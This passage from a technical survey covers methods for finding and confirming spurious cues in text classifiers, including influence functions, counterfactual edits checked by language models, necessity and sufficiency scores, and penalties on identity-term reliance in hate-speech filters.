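This result is weaker for developers than it may seem. The cue was unknown to an imagined human user, but the detector had learned from 70 networks with that same cue, and someone looking for an unknown cue can't assemble such a collection. The perfect scores are also suspicious. In the researchers' simulation, ideal heat maps gave the detector no useful information on cue-free images from other classes (0.492), because those images contain no cue for a network to use. With real heat maps, the detector scored 1.000 on such images, so it probably recognised side effects of training on altered data. The two studies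 are compatible, because explanations can contain a trace of the shortcut that people can't read.

### Tracing a prediction to training examples

Sometimes the cue is in the training data but not in the text being inspected. If most positive training reviews include a rating such as "9/10", a classifier may label a positive review negative because it has no rating, so no word in the review caused the error. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) demonstrates the problem with a patch planted in training images. A heat map of a misclassified test image could not reveal the patch, because the image didn't contain it.

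Influence functions search for that evidence by estimating how a prediction would change if one training example had counted for slightly more or less. The influence of example *i* is

$$I_i = \nabla_\theta L_{\hat{y}}^{\top} \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L(x_i, y_i), \qquad H = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla_\theta^2 L(x_j, y_j)$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, $L(x_i, y_i)$ is the loss on the training example, and $L_{\hat{y}}$ is the loss on the test text, taking the network's prediction as the correct label. The two gradients measure how each loss changes with the parameters. If the same change lowers both, the training example supports the prediction and its influence is positive. The matrix *H* describes how sharply the training loss curves, and its inverse gives more weight to parameter changes that raise that loss only slightly.

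With a single parameter, a test gradient of 0.6, a training gradient of 0.4 and a curvature of 2 give an influence of 0.6 × 0.4 / 2 = 0.12. If the training gradient is −0.4, the influence is −0.12, and removing the example should make the network more confident. Removing one of 10,000 examples changes its weight by only 1/10,000, so the test loss would shift by about 0.000012. Because one example rarely matters much, developers look for patterns among the most influential ones.

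The estimate is guaranteed to be accurate only for models simpler than BERT, so Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) checked it by retraining in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*. When they removed the tenth of the training data with the most positive influence, BERT's confidence in its predictions fell by 6.0% on film reviews and 11.6% on natural language inference. Removing a random tenth lowered it by 1.7% on the reviews and barely changed it on inference. The method was slow, taking about ten minutes per test text on a graphics card even with eight of BERT's twelve layers frozen and only 10,000 training examples.

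Han and colleagues then looked for the word-overlap shortcut. For one test pair, "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and "The secretary encouraged the manager", the most influential training pairs had high word overlap between their two sentences, although they had nothing to do with managers or secretaries. In one of them, the two sentences were identical.

The researchers measured the pattern by plotting each training pair's overlap against its influence and fitting a quadratic curve. A positive quadratic coefficient means that overlap is higher among the most supportive and most opposing pairs than among those in between. The coefficients below are in thousandths.

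| Test pairs | Overlap | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| HANS, predicted entailment | 3.28 | – |
| HANS, predicted non-entailment | 3.30 | – |
| Ordinary MNLI pairs | 0.65 | – |
| HANS, true entailments | 3.05 | −1.13 |
| The same pairs with "not" added | 0.53 | 0.27 |

Overlap mattered equally whichever label the network predicted for the HANS pairs, so a correct prediction of "non-entailment" did not mean that the network was unaffected by overlap. Adding "not" weakened the pattern for overlap and introduced one for negation.

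Han and colleagues call such a pattern a necessary but not sufficient condition for reliance. Every HANS pair has complete overlap, so training pairs with high overlap may be influential simply because they resemble the test pair. Han and colleagues also knew in advance which property to plot. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) traces a cue in toxicity data to particular stages of training, but it too starts from a cue already suspected, demographic identity.

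### Word scores inside training examples

Readers still have to work out what influential examples have in common. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) automated part of this step in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*. Their training-feature attribution calculates how much each word in a training example contributes to that example's influence, for instance by taking the gradient of the influence with respect to the word's vector. A program then collects the top word from each highly influential example and counts how often each one recurs.

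They tested it on two known cues, the numerical rating in some IMDb reviews and word overlap in HANS. Reversing the rating changed 34% of predictions, so the IMDb classifier relied on it. For IMDb, the table shows how often a rating number was among the top five words, and for HANS, how often the top word in an influential training pair appeared in both sentences.

| Method | Rating (%) | Overlap (%) |
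|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.7 | 16.7 |
| Gradient on the test text | 64.0 | – |
| Integrated gradients on the test text | 78.0 | – |
| Influential examples alone | 0.0 | 32.0 |
| Influential examples with gradient | 98.0 | 37.9 |
| Similar examples with gradient | 84.0 | 71.6 |
| Similar examples with integrated gradients | 53.0 | 80.9 |

"Similar examples" are those whose internal vectors lie closest to the test text's. The combinations did well, but the one that worked best for overlap worked worst for ratings, so someone looking for an unknown cue wouldn't know which to choose. All the test texts also contained the cue, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues call the need for such a test set the biggest caveat to their approach.

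The researchers came closer to finding an unsuspected cue in a dataset of hateful, offensive and harmless tweets. They noticed nothing unusual when they read the influential tweets. When they applied training-feature attribution to misclassified tweets, excluding words from a list of hateful terms, it highlighted "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is". Masking "white" changed the prediction in 33.3% of the tweets that contained it, compared with 13.6% for "you", 7.6% for "!" and 1.8% for a random token. The punctuation marks are convincing spurious cues. "White" is less clear, because it is part of an insult in "white trash", and masking it may change the correct label.

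The method also led the researchers to a cue in the structure of questions. On BoolQ, training questions of the form "Is X the same as Y?" influenced the model's answers to other questions of that form. When the researchers changed "the same as" to "different from", every answer should have reversed, but only 23% did.

A better gradient score might have improved these results. Pezeshkpour and colleagues used the mean, and Bastings and colleagues blame that choice for the 12% to 13% accuracy that Pezeshkpour's team got on single planted tokens. The mean is probably only part of the reason, since it did considerably better in Bastings and colleagues' own test.

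### What people find with explanations

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also had nine graduate students look for planted cues in a film-review classifier. The cues were sets of adjectives, first names or pronouns. For each task, a student saw explanations of ten misclassified reviews and could test the classifier on new sentences.

| Explanation | Cues identified (%) | Sentences tried | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
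| Influential examples | 3.7 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.6 | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Both kinds combined (gradient scores) | 47.0 | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Most students who saw only influential examples gave up early. Even with the best method, participants found fewer than half the cues, although they had experience with similar models and knew to look for words that accompanied a label. The ranking of the methods is tentative because only nine people took part.

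A larger study, *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019), tested whether people could tell a good classifier from a poor one. Participants saw the words that two convolutional networks had used to reach the same prediction, and said which network was more reasonable. Scores ran from −1 (confidently wrong) to 1 (confidently right). On product reviews, where the poor network had been trained too briefly, the best of seven explanation methods scored 0.07, which was not significantly different from the 0.02 scored by random highlights.

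On scientific abstracts, the poor network had trained on a few narrow topics, which is closer to the problem of spurious cues. The best method scored 0.24 when both networks were right, while random highlights scored below zero. When both were wrong, no method was clearly best. Participants tended to prefer whichever explanation highlighted more text. Across all its tasks, the study had 367 participants for the reviews and 121 for the abstracts.

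People did better when they judged what a network had learned overall. In Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni's *FIND* (2020), crowdworkers looked at word clouds for the 30 features of a convolutional network and chose the class that each cloud suggested, if any. The researchers switched off features that the network used in a way that conflicted with the majority answer. One network distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and many of its features for atheism responded to people's names, such as "Keith" and "Schneider". Nobody had told the workers to look for names. Switching off about 14 features lowered the F1 score on the original data from 0.853 to 0.828, but raised it on web pages about religion from 0.731 to 0.799.

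This is the best evidence here that ordinary people can remove a cue nobody has pointed out to them, though the researchers chose a dataset known for such cues. When workers followed the same procedure for abusive language, switching off the features they rejected increased the gender bias, even though the instructions told them not to treat gendered words as evidence for either class. Many of the remaining features mixed abuse with gender, as in "these girls are terrible", so the workers had judged them relevant. The procedure would also be harder to apply to BERT-base, which has 768 features in its final layer instead of 30.

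Results from studies on images are mixed. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to rely on snow in the background. Fewer than half of the graduate students in the study mentioned snow before seeing explanations, and almost all identified it afterwards. In the 54-person study in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), however, participants relied mainly on a model's predictions to judge whether it was defective, even when they had attributions. People recognise snow as soon as they see it highlighted, which may explain much of the difference.

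Recent evidence from studies with people is thin, especially for text. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) describes six sessions in which computer science students marked spurious concepts in image classifiers. *From Attribution to Action* (2026) reports a study in which eight participants could strengthen or weaken components of an image model. Seven recognised that writing on an image had misled the model, and all eight recognised a gender bias. The cues were conspicuous, and everyone corrected both faults, so the tasks were too easy to show how much the tool helped. One participant fixed the first fault by trial and error, in four attempts, without identifying the problem.

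Automated systems such as *UNMASK* reduce the dependence on a person noticing the cue, by proposing candidates that a developer can then test.

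## Confirming a suspected cue by editing the text

The direct test of whether a classifier relies on a word is a counterfactual edit, which changes the cue but not the correct label. A high attribution score does not show this reliance, and neither does a strong correlation in the training data.

### The paired effect

Let $x_j$ be a text that contains the cue, $x'_j$ its edited version, and $p(y \mid x)$ the probability that the classifier gives to the label *y*. The paired effect of the edit is

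$$\Delta_j = p(y \mid x'_j) - p(y \mid x_j)$$

A negative value means that the cue was pushing the classifier towards *y*. Suppose a developer suspects that a film-review classifier treats "Spielberg" as a sign of a positive review, and replaces the name with "Smith" in four sentences. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Original sentence | Probability of "positive" | After the edit | Effect |
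|---|---|---|---|
| Spielberg's new film is dull | 0.58 | 0.33 | −0.25 |
| I walked out of the Spielberg film | 0.40 | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Spielberg's best work in years | 0.95 | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| The Spielberg film has a weak ending | 0.46 | 0.32 | −0.14 |

The average effect is −0.13, so the name adds 13 percentage points to the probability of a positive label. With a threshold of 0.5, only the first predicted label changes, so a developer who counted only changed labels would miss most of the effect.

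A paired *t*-test checks whether chance could explain the average. It divides the average by its standard error, which here gives −0.13 / (0.112 / √4) = −2.3. With only four pairs, chance would produce a value at least this far from zero about one time in ten. The same average and spread over 20 pairs would give −5.2, which is very unlikely to arise by chance.

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) call $\Delta_j$ an individual causal concept effect and point out that edits written by people only approximate it. Nobody can observe the true counterfactual, which is the text that would have existed if one thing had been different and everything else had stayed the same. The researchers therefore generate the texts with a language model. For example, the model writes a CV from a list of attributes, a template and an author's persona. They then change one attribute, hold all the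 random choices fixed, and have the model write the CV again.

The resulting pairs are exact counterfactuals, but only for synthetic texts. Changing one attribute also changes any attribute that depends on it. For example, if the causal model lets age affect work experience, changing the age changes both. The pairs therefore test something broader than whether a classifier relies on one cue while the rest of the text keeps its meaning.

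### From proposed cues to tested ones

Ravuru and Srivastava built *UNMASK*, a system that automates both proposing cues and testing them with edits. They applied it to BERT and RoBERTa models trained on MNLI and on the forum comments labelled for toxicity, and to BERT models trained on film reviews.

First, the researchers give the language model GPT-4o 5,000 training examples without their labels, in batches of 40. For each batch, it generates up to five surface patterns, each written as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any text. The code for negation checks whether the hypothesis contains any of 21 words, such as "never", "no" and "didn't". Because each cue is defined in code, the researchers can apply the same definition to the training data and the edited texts. But this method can't find cues that no short rule can capture, such as tone or topic.

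A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches its description, and the system merges near-duplicates. On MNLI this reduced 625 proposals to 172. Statistical tests then look for an association between each cue and a label in 70% of the examples, and again in the other 30%. The odds ratio has to be at least 1.5 both times:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{P(y \mid \text{cue}) \,/\, (1 - P(y \mid \text{cue}))}{P(y \mid \text{no cue}) \,/\, (1 - P(y \mid \text{no cue}))}$$

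The odds ratio between the negation words and contradiction is 2.86. About 53% of hypotheses with one of these words are contradictions, which implies about 28% of those without one are. The system scores the remaining cues by how strongly they are associated with the label, how common they are and how well they predict it, then keeps the top ten.

The next step is to run the classifier on texts that contain the cue but whose correct label differs from the one associated with it, such as entailments with "never" in the hypothesis. The cue passes if the classifier predicts the cue's label more often on these texts than on texts without the cue. This screen removed none of the ten cues for MNLI or toxicity, on either network. Passing is weak evidence, since texts with the cue may differ from the others in many ways.

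Finally, GPT-4o edits texts to remove the cue while preserving the correct label. The Python code confirms that the cue is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the edited text without being told what the label should be. If an edit fails either check, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. Ravuru and Srivastava count a cue as confirmed if the edits lower the probability of its label by more than 3 points on average, with a *p*-value below 0.01. (Their printed formula subtracts the edited text's probability from itself, which would always give zero. The second term should be the original text's probability.)

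### What the edits confirmed

The edits confirmed nine of the ten MNLI cues on BERT and six on RoBERTa, with the same result in all three training runs. The table shows six of the ten cues.

| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Mean change (points) | Confirmed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis share more than two words | entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | both |
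| Negation word in hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| Absolute words of opposite meaning, such as "all" and "nothing" | contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | neither |

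The mean changes must be BERT's, at least for the cues that only BERT used, because editing those cues moved RoBERTa's predictions by less than 3 points.

Ravuru and Srivastava begin with the word "never". They write that its odds ratio of 2.86, which is actually the figure for the whole list of 21 negation words, doesn't show whether a BERT network trained on MNLI relies on it. Both networks did rely on the negation words. The fourth cue in the table has a much higher odds ratio, yet removing it had almost no effect on RoBERTa, with a *t* of −0.11 over 78 pairs. As with the planted actor names, no one could have predicted this difference from the training data alone.

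The researchers make the same point with the last cue, which has the highest odds ratio and failed the test on both networks, but the evidence here is weaker. Although the mean change of −7.4 points is almost as large as the −7.9 for negation words, it comes from 27 pairs instead of 421. The researchers calculate that the test had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the observed size. An effect with the same mean and spread would have passed with about 70 pairs, so it is still unclear whether BERT relies on this cue.

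On film reviews, the statistical filters picked out words such as "terrible" and "excellent", with odds ratios averaging about 5. The edits confirmed none of the five cues tested on SST-2 and none of the eight on IMDb, and the average changes were below one point. A search for spurious cues should reject these words, because they express the sentiment that the label measures. BERT may still rely on them, however. To remove "terrible" and keep a review negative, GPT-4o has to leave or add other negative wording, which may be enough for BERT to predict the same label.

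### Toxicity cues and edits that remove only one

On the forum comments, seven of the ten cues concerned social groups or prejudice. Six of these contained identity terms, and between them they covered six of the eight groups that annotators had marked in the data, though the system had no access to those marks. It missed the terms for men and women. Removing the cues caused much larger changes than on MNLI. These are the average drops in BERT's probability of "toxic":

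| Cue | Drop (points) |
|---|---|
| Insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" | 66.8 |
| Names of ethnic, religious or racial groups | 52.1 |
| Sexual orientation terms | 49.4 |
| Religious words | 43.0 |
| Frequent use of "you" | 39.7 |
| Interjections | 24.3 |

These figures overstate the effect of each cue alone. When a comment contains several cues, GPT-4o tries to remove them all, and the whole drop counts toward each cue's figure. For example, if a comment contains "gay", "stupid" and several uses of "you", the figure for sexual orientation terms includes the effect of deleting the insult. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the measured effect is an upper bound for any single cue.

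They therefore ran a stricter test in which each edit removes one cue and preserves the others. Nine of the ten cues passed on BERT. Interjections did not (*p* = 0.068), which suggests that cues removed alongside them probably caused much of their 24-point drop. The stricter test supports the conclusion that BERT relies on the identity terms, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

BERT does rely on the insults, but they aren't spurious cues, because an insult is usually a good reason to call a comment toxic.

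The researchers also used the cues to retrain the classifiers. On MNLI, they trained BERT alongside a small model given only the cues, so that BERT learns less from examples the cues already explain. The best version raised accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0%. On the forum comments, they retrained only the last layer, on groups balanced by cue and label. Accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy, such as toxic comments that mention Christians, rose from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. An earlier study had reached 70.1% with hand-labelled groups.

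The edits are mainly useful for diagnosis and contributed little to these gains. Retraining BERT with all ten toxicity cues, including the one that failed the stricter test, gave 70.7% instead of 71.8%, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs.

### Necessary words and sufficient words

Removing a word shows whether the prediction depended on it, but not whether the word would have been enough by itself. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) measure the two properties separately in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*. A word's necessity is the probability that the prediction changes when the word changes. Its sufficiency is the probability that the word produces the prediction when the rest of the text is different.

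Joshi and colleagues applied necessity and sufficiency to the true label, whereas Balkır and colleagues applied them to the classifier's output. In "I hate women", the word "women" should have high necessity for a hate speech classifier, since hate speech has to target a group, and low sufficiency, since mentioning a group isn't hateful in itself.

To estimate the scores, the researchers mask random sets of words and have a language model fill each gap with one to seven tokens. The versions in which the word changed count towards its necessity, and those in which it stayed count towards its sufficiency. For a text of *n* words, of which *k* were replaced in version *z*, the estimates are in essence

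$$N_i = \frac{\sum_{z:\, i \text{ replaced}} \frac{1}{k_z}\,[z \text{ not flagged}]}{\sum_{z:\, i \text{ replaced}} \frac{1}{k_z}}, \qquad S_i = \frac{\sum_{z:\, i \text{ kept}} \frac{1}{n - k_z}\,[z \text{ flagged}]}{\sum_{z:\, i \text{ kept}} \frac{1}{n - k_z}} - b$$

The brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, and *b* is a baseline rate of flagging. The weights give a word more credit when it was the only one replaced, or the only one kept. Here is a small invented example for "women" in "I hate women":

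| Version | Counts towards | Weight | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| I hate surprises | necessity | 1 | no |
| I hate my neighbours | necessity | 1 | yes |
| I missed the bus | necessity | 1/2 | no |
| I love women | sufficiency | 1/2 | yes |
| She coaches women | sufficiency | 1 | no |

The necessity is (1 + 0.5) / 2.5 = 0.60 and the sufficiency, with a baseline of zero, is 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.33. The researchers used about 100 versions per word for each score.

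The gap-filling model was trained only on harmless texts. A model trained on all the data might complete "___ Muslims" with something hateful. The classifier would rightly flag the result, which would make the sufficiency score for "Muslims" misleadingly high.

Balkır and colleagues used six BERT classifiers to score the words "women" and "Muslims" in hateful sentences from HateCheck, a suite of handwritten tests that fills the same templates with the names of different groups. The classifiers were trained on three datasets with labels for either hate speech or abuse in general. The table shows four of them, named by dataset and label. Its last column shows how often the classifier flagged neutral or positive sentences about the group.

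| Classifier | Term | Necessity | Sufficiency | SHAP score | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | women | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 2% |
| | Muslims | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | women | 0.54 | 0.34 | −0.07 | 2% |
| | Muslims | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | women | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 31% |
| | Muslims | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | women | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 36% |
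| | Muslims | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 82% |

"Muslims" has almost the same SHAP score in the two abuse classifiers, 0.39 and 0.37, but one flags 78% of harmless sentences about Muslims and the other 22%. The term's sufficiency score, which is measured by placing it in mostly harmless text, differs clearly between the two. Over all six classifiers and both terms, sufficiency has a correlation of about 0.95 with the share of harmless sentences flagged, compared with 0.76 for SHAP. Part of this advantage is expected, because the harmless test sentences also place the term in a similar context. LIME did worse than SHAP, giving "Muslims" an average score of about zero in a classifier that flagged 78% of the harmless sentences about Muslims.

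The Founta abuse classifier comes closest to treating a term as sufficient but not necessary. "Muslims" has a sufficiency of 0.82 and a necessity of 0.65. When the researchers masked words instead of replacing them, necessity fell to 0.36 and sufficiency did not change. The word often triggers the abuse label in harmless text, but removing it from a hateful sentence often leaves the label unchanged, because "hate" or "disgusting" also triggers the label. A developer who tested this filter only by deleting "Muslims" from flagged hateful posts could conclude that the word hardly matters, even though the filter still flags harmless posts about Muslims. A removal test therefore needs to include harmless texts or be paired with a test that inserts the cue where it was absent.

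Low necessity suggests a different fault, which is flagging insults aimed at objects, such as a complaint about cauliflower. The same classifier flagged 37% of these sentences, while the Vidgen hate classifier, which had the highest necessity scores, flagged none.

The altered texts varied in fluency and tended to become less fluent as the model filled more gaps. Balkır and colleagues suggest showing users these texts so they can decide whether to trust a score. The method also takes a lot of computation, since 120 test sentences required 66,120 altered texts.

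### What else an edit changes

A language model asked to remove one cue may also correct the spelling, soften the tone or shorten the text. A paired effect then includes the classifier's response to those changes. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, address this by rewriting twice. They first rewrite the text to remove the attribute, giving $x'$, and then rewrite $x'$ to restore it, giving $x''$. They compare the two rewrites and leave out the original:

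$$\Delta^{\text{RATE}} = f(x') - f(x'')$$

The researchers designed the method for reward models, which score the answers of language models. In one test, they added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then estimated how much beginning with a vowel affected a reward model's score. The true effect should be close to zero. One misspelt review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also fixed the typos without being asked, which raised the score to −5.6. The difference of 2.0 between the original and this rewrite is due entirely to spelling. GPT-4o then rewrote the rewrite to begin with a vowel again. This second rewrite had no typos and also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero.

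Over the whole dataset, the error from a single rewrite grew with the number of typos, while the error from a double rewrite stayed near zero. A second test measured the effect of length on a DistilBERT sentiment classifier. Both estimates were close to zero, but the single-rewrite estimate drifted as the researchers increased the correlation between length and sentiment.

The correction assumes that the side effects are the same in both directions and that the score responds to them separately from the attribute. Neither assumption is safe for toxic comments. A language model may soften a comment when it removes an insult, then refuse to make it as harsh again when it puts one back.

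*UNMASK* compares GPT-4o's edits with texts written by people, so the effects it measures could include a response to GPT-4o's style. The film reviews happen to serve as a control. GPT-4o's edits moved those predictions by less than a point, so its style had little effect on the sentiment classifiers. That doesn't rule out a larger effect on toxicity filters, where politeness matters more. A better control would be to have GPT-4o rewrite the comments but leave the cue in.

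An edit can also remove the listed cue words but keep their meaning. In an example from Ravuru and Srivastava, the original hypothesis said that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form, because "no one" knows the style. The edited version says the temples "cannot" take that form because the style is unknown. The code counts the negation cue as removed because its list includes "can't" but not "cannot". If BERT responds to negation in general, such edits will understate how much it relies on negation. This edit also removed four cues at once.

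### Whether the label really stayed the same

The paired effect means little if the edit changes the correct label, which easily happens when the suspected cue is word overlap. Joshi and colleagues give the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor". Replacing "actor", "paid" or "doctor" with another word reduces the overlap but also changes the correct label from entailment to neutral. Most simple ways of removing overlap fail for this reason, so the test depends on the judge rejecting them.

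As precautions, Ravuru and Srivastava used a judge from a different model family than the editor and withheld the intended label from it. They chose this judge after testing six models on 1,350 inference pairs on which people often disagree. It matched the majority label 80.3% of the time.

Choosing a judge from a different model family is sensible but gives limited protection. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies. GPT-4o and its judge could therefore both overlook the same change in meaning.

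In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared the labels that 15 judge models gave to edited texts with the labels chosen by 90 people. Judges from another model family that had not been fine-tuned on the task agreed with people best, which supports the choice of judge in *UNMASK*. But even the best judge's estimate of how many edits had changed the label differed from the human figure by 22.78 points on average. Those edits were meant to change the label, so the error could be smaller for edits meant to preserve it.

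In Ravuru and Srivastava's own audit, one reviewer read 100 accepted edits and found that 98 removed the cue and 94 preserved the label (49 of 50 toxicity edits and 45 of 50 inference edits). The five inference edits that changed the label narrowed or softened the meaning, for instance by replacing "never" with "rarely".

Five softened edits in fifty are enough to affect the smaller results. If a softened edit rightly lowered the probability of contradiction by 60 points, one such edit in ten would lower the average by 6 points, and the measured drops for the six contradiction cues were only 6.7 to 10.1 points. The drops of 11 to 15 points for word overlap and length leave more room for error.

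The researchers ran BERT and RoBERTa on the same edits, so RoBERTa's results help check whether the edits weakened the contradiction. If many of them had, RoBERTa's probability should have fallen too. It barely moved for the cue that combines "there", "was", "is" or "are" with "no" or "none", so faulty edits are unlikely to explain BERT's drop of 6.8 points. Both networks' probabilities fell for the negation words, so in that case the comparison can't separate reliance on the cue from a change in meaning.

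## Identity terms and alarming words in harmful-content filters

Ravuru and Srivastava's edits showed that a BERT toxicity classifier relied on the names of religious and ethnic groups. A filter can't ignore those names, because a sentence is often hateful only if it mentions a group. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) tried to reduce how much a group's name affects the classification by itself, while still letting the classifier use the name together with the words around it.

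### Scoring a word apart from its sentence

When plain occlusion removes "Muslims" from "I hate Muslims", the change in the output includes the effect of combining the word with "hate", which a good classifier should use. Sampling and occlusion (SOC) reduces this effect by averaging over other contexts. A pre-trained language model writes new words around the phrase, within a fixed window, and the rest of the text stays as it was. For each version, the program compares the classifier's output with the phrase in place and with padding tokens instead:

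$$\phi(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x_\delta}\bigl[s(x) - s(x \setminus p)\bigr]$$

Here $s$ is the logit for "hate" minus the logit for "not hate", $x_\delta$ is the sampled context, and $x \setminus p$ is the text with the phrase $p$ replaced by padding. The scores in this example are invented.

| Text | Score with "Muslims" | Score with padding | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| I hate Muslims (original) | 3.0 | −1.0 | 4.0 |
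| I met Muslims | 0.5 | −1.0 | 1.5 |
| We invited Muslims | 0.2 | −0.8 | 1.0 |
| They are Muslims | −0.1 | −0.6 | 0.5 |

Plain occlusion uses only the first row and gives "Muslims" a score of 4.0. SOC averages the three sampled rows and gives it 1.0.

Kennedy and colleagues trained BERT on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech, and averaged each word's SOC score over the test posts. Many of the 20 highest-scoring words were slurs, but "mosques" ranked 4th, "jews" 6th, "islam" 11th, "muhammad" 15th and "muslim" 20th. The list also included "nihon", "niro" and "nitrous", which few developers would have thought to test. These words begin with the same two letters as the top-ranked word, a racial slur. BERT splits rare words into pieces, so they may have scored highly because they share a piece with the slur.

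### Penalising the score

The researchers then added the squared SOC scores of listed identity terms to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_{w \in x \cap S} \phi(w)^2$$

*S* is the list of terms and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α at 0.1, "Muslims" in the example adds 0.1 to the loss. A penalty on plain occlusion would add 1.6, which would discourage the classifier from responding to "hate Muslims" as a combination. The method separates a term's effect from that of its context imperfectly, because training used a window of only five words and five samples per term. Hateful words outside the window stayed in the text and could still affect the score.

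To measure false alarms, Kennedy and colleagues collected 12,500 *New York Times* articles containing the listed terms. They assumed that the articles contained no hate speech except in quotations, so nearly every flagged article would be a false alarm. All figures are percentages averaged over ten training runs.

| Training | Precision on Gab | Recall on Gab | News articles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
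| Ordinary BERT | 69.9 | 66.8 | 22.2 |
| Listed terms deleted from all texts | 67.6 | 60.1 | 10.2 |
| Penalty on plain occlusion, α = 0.1 | 60.6 | 69.7 | 10.6 |
| Penalty on SOC, α = 0.1 | 70.2 | 69.0 | 16.8 |
| Penalty on SOC, α = 1 | 64.3 | 69.4 | 9.9 |

The stronger SOC penalty more than halved the false alarms on news. Deleting the terms removed nearly as many, but the classifier then missed more of the hateful posts on Gab. With the stronger penalty, a larger share of the Gab posts the classifier flagged were harmless. The weaker penalty did not increase that share, but it removed only about a quarter of the false alarms on news.

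The results on Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, were less striking. A classifier trained on its posts initially flagged only 7.7% of the news articles, and the stronger penalty lowered this to 4.6%. The penalty also did not consistently make classifiers better at recognising hate on the other site. With the stronger penalty, the F1 score rose from 53.8 to 56.8 for a classifier trained on Stormfront and tested on Gab, but fell from 42.8 to 39.2 for one trained on Gab and tested on Stormfront.

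After training with the penalty, "muslim" dropped from 20th to about 1,875th in the SOC ranking. This is weak evidence that the classifier relies less on the word, because training directly penalised this score. The news articles provide a more independent test. The new top 20 included "poisoned", "blamed" and "infection", which Kennedy and colleagues interpret as more general signs of hate speech. But it also included "alive", "ought" and "stayed", the last of which had risen more than 5,600 places. These may be new spurious cues that the classifier uses in place of some of the old ones.

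### What a fixed list leaves out

The list of 25 terms came from the highest-weighted words of a simple linear classifier trained on the same Gab posts. It did not include "mosques" or "muhammad", although BERT gave both a higher SOC score than "muslim". The penalty carried over to them only partly, with "mosques" falling to about 264th and "muhammad" to about 650th.

A list built this way also reflects whom the users of one site attack. It has no terms for immigrants or disabled people, and only ten of its words predicted hate speech strongly enough on Stormfront for the researchers to use them there. The list also can't separate the senses of a word. It includes "white" and "race", which in a newspaper often refer to the White House or an election, so some of the false alarms that the penalty removed may have been unrelated to social groups.

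Making the list of identity terms longer can add words that have little to do with identity. Schäfer, Heid and Klinger (2024), in *Hierarchical Adversarial Correction to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxicity Detection*, built a list automatically from the forum comments, in which annotators had marked 24 identities. They scored each word by normalised pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often a word and a label occur together than chance would predict and has a maximum of 1. For the label "Muslim", "mosque" scored 0.65 and "quran" 0.63, but "world" scored 0.71 and "europe" 0.70, so any threshold low enough to include "mosque" also includes "world". With a threshold of 0.6, the list grew to 751 words. Masking them all lowered the F1 score for toxicity from 0.64 to 0.55.

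Schäfer and colleagues proposed an alternative that uses the identity labels directly. They trained an extra classifier to predict the identity from BERT's internal vectors, while training BERT to make that prediction harder. In its simplest form, each update to BERT's parameters θ is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \left( \frac{\partial J_{\text{tox}}}{\partial \theta} - \lambda \frac{\partial J_{\text{id}}}{\partial \theta} \right)$$

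where η is the learning rate, and $J_{\text{tox}}$ and $J_{\text{id}}$ are the losses for predicting toxicity and identity. The minus sign before λ pushes BERT towards vectors from which the identity is harder to read. This covers any wording that reveals the group, because annotators can mark a comment as being about Muslims even if it only mentions a mosque.

The F1 score for toxicity stayed at 0.63, and the researchers report better results on groups absent from the training data. It is less clear how much identity information the method removed. The extra classifier's F1 score was only 0.07 on ordinary BERT's vectors and 0.05 after the correction. When the researchers trained BERT to keep identity information, the score was 0.38. Ordinary BERT may therefore have held little information about specific groups in a form a linear layer could read.

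### Reliance on the words around an identity

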